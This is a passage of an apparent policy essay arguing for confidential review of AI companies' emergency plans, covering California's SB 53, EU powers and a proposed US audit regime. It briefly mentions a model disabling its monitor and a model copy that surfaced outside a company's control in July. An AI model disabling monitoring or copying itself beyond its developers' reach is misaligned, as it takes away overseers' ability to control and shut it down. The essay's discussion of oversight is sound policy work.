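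In a confidential review, the reviewer could ask for the records of the last drill, or phone the person on duty at night and ask what they would do if a model disabled its monitor. The company could answer frankly because attackers and rivals wouldn't see the answer and it wouldn't serve as marketing. Confidential review would also help show why companies publish so little. A company with a plan could show it to the reviewer without publishing it, so a company that refused could no longer blame the risk of publication.

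The laws provide only part of this. California receives companies' summaries, but reading a summary doesn't verify it. The European Commission has more power, since it can demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a US proposal that comes closer, under which federally licensed auditors would examine the developers of the most capable models. Some in the industry have objected to the proposal's audits and data-sharing requirements, and they have a point about data-sharing, which adds to the risk of leaks.

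The main objection to confidential review is that the public can't check the result, whereas it can check Guidelight's scores. Readers can't tell whether a reassuring statement came from a careful reviewer or a careless one. California's approach to incident reports has a similar problem. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised totals, so people will know how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

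Reviewers could answer much of this objection by publishing a few standard facts about every company: whether it has a written plan, who can order a shutdown, how long the last drill took and what it didn't let them see. SB 53 already has a similar rule for frameworks. A company may remove sensitive details from the published version, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years.

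Reviewers have reason to be careful because a later incident could prove such statements wrong. If a reviewer had reported in June that OpenAI could find and stop every copy of a model within an hour, the copy that turned up on 29 July would have discredited both the reviewer and the company.
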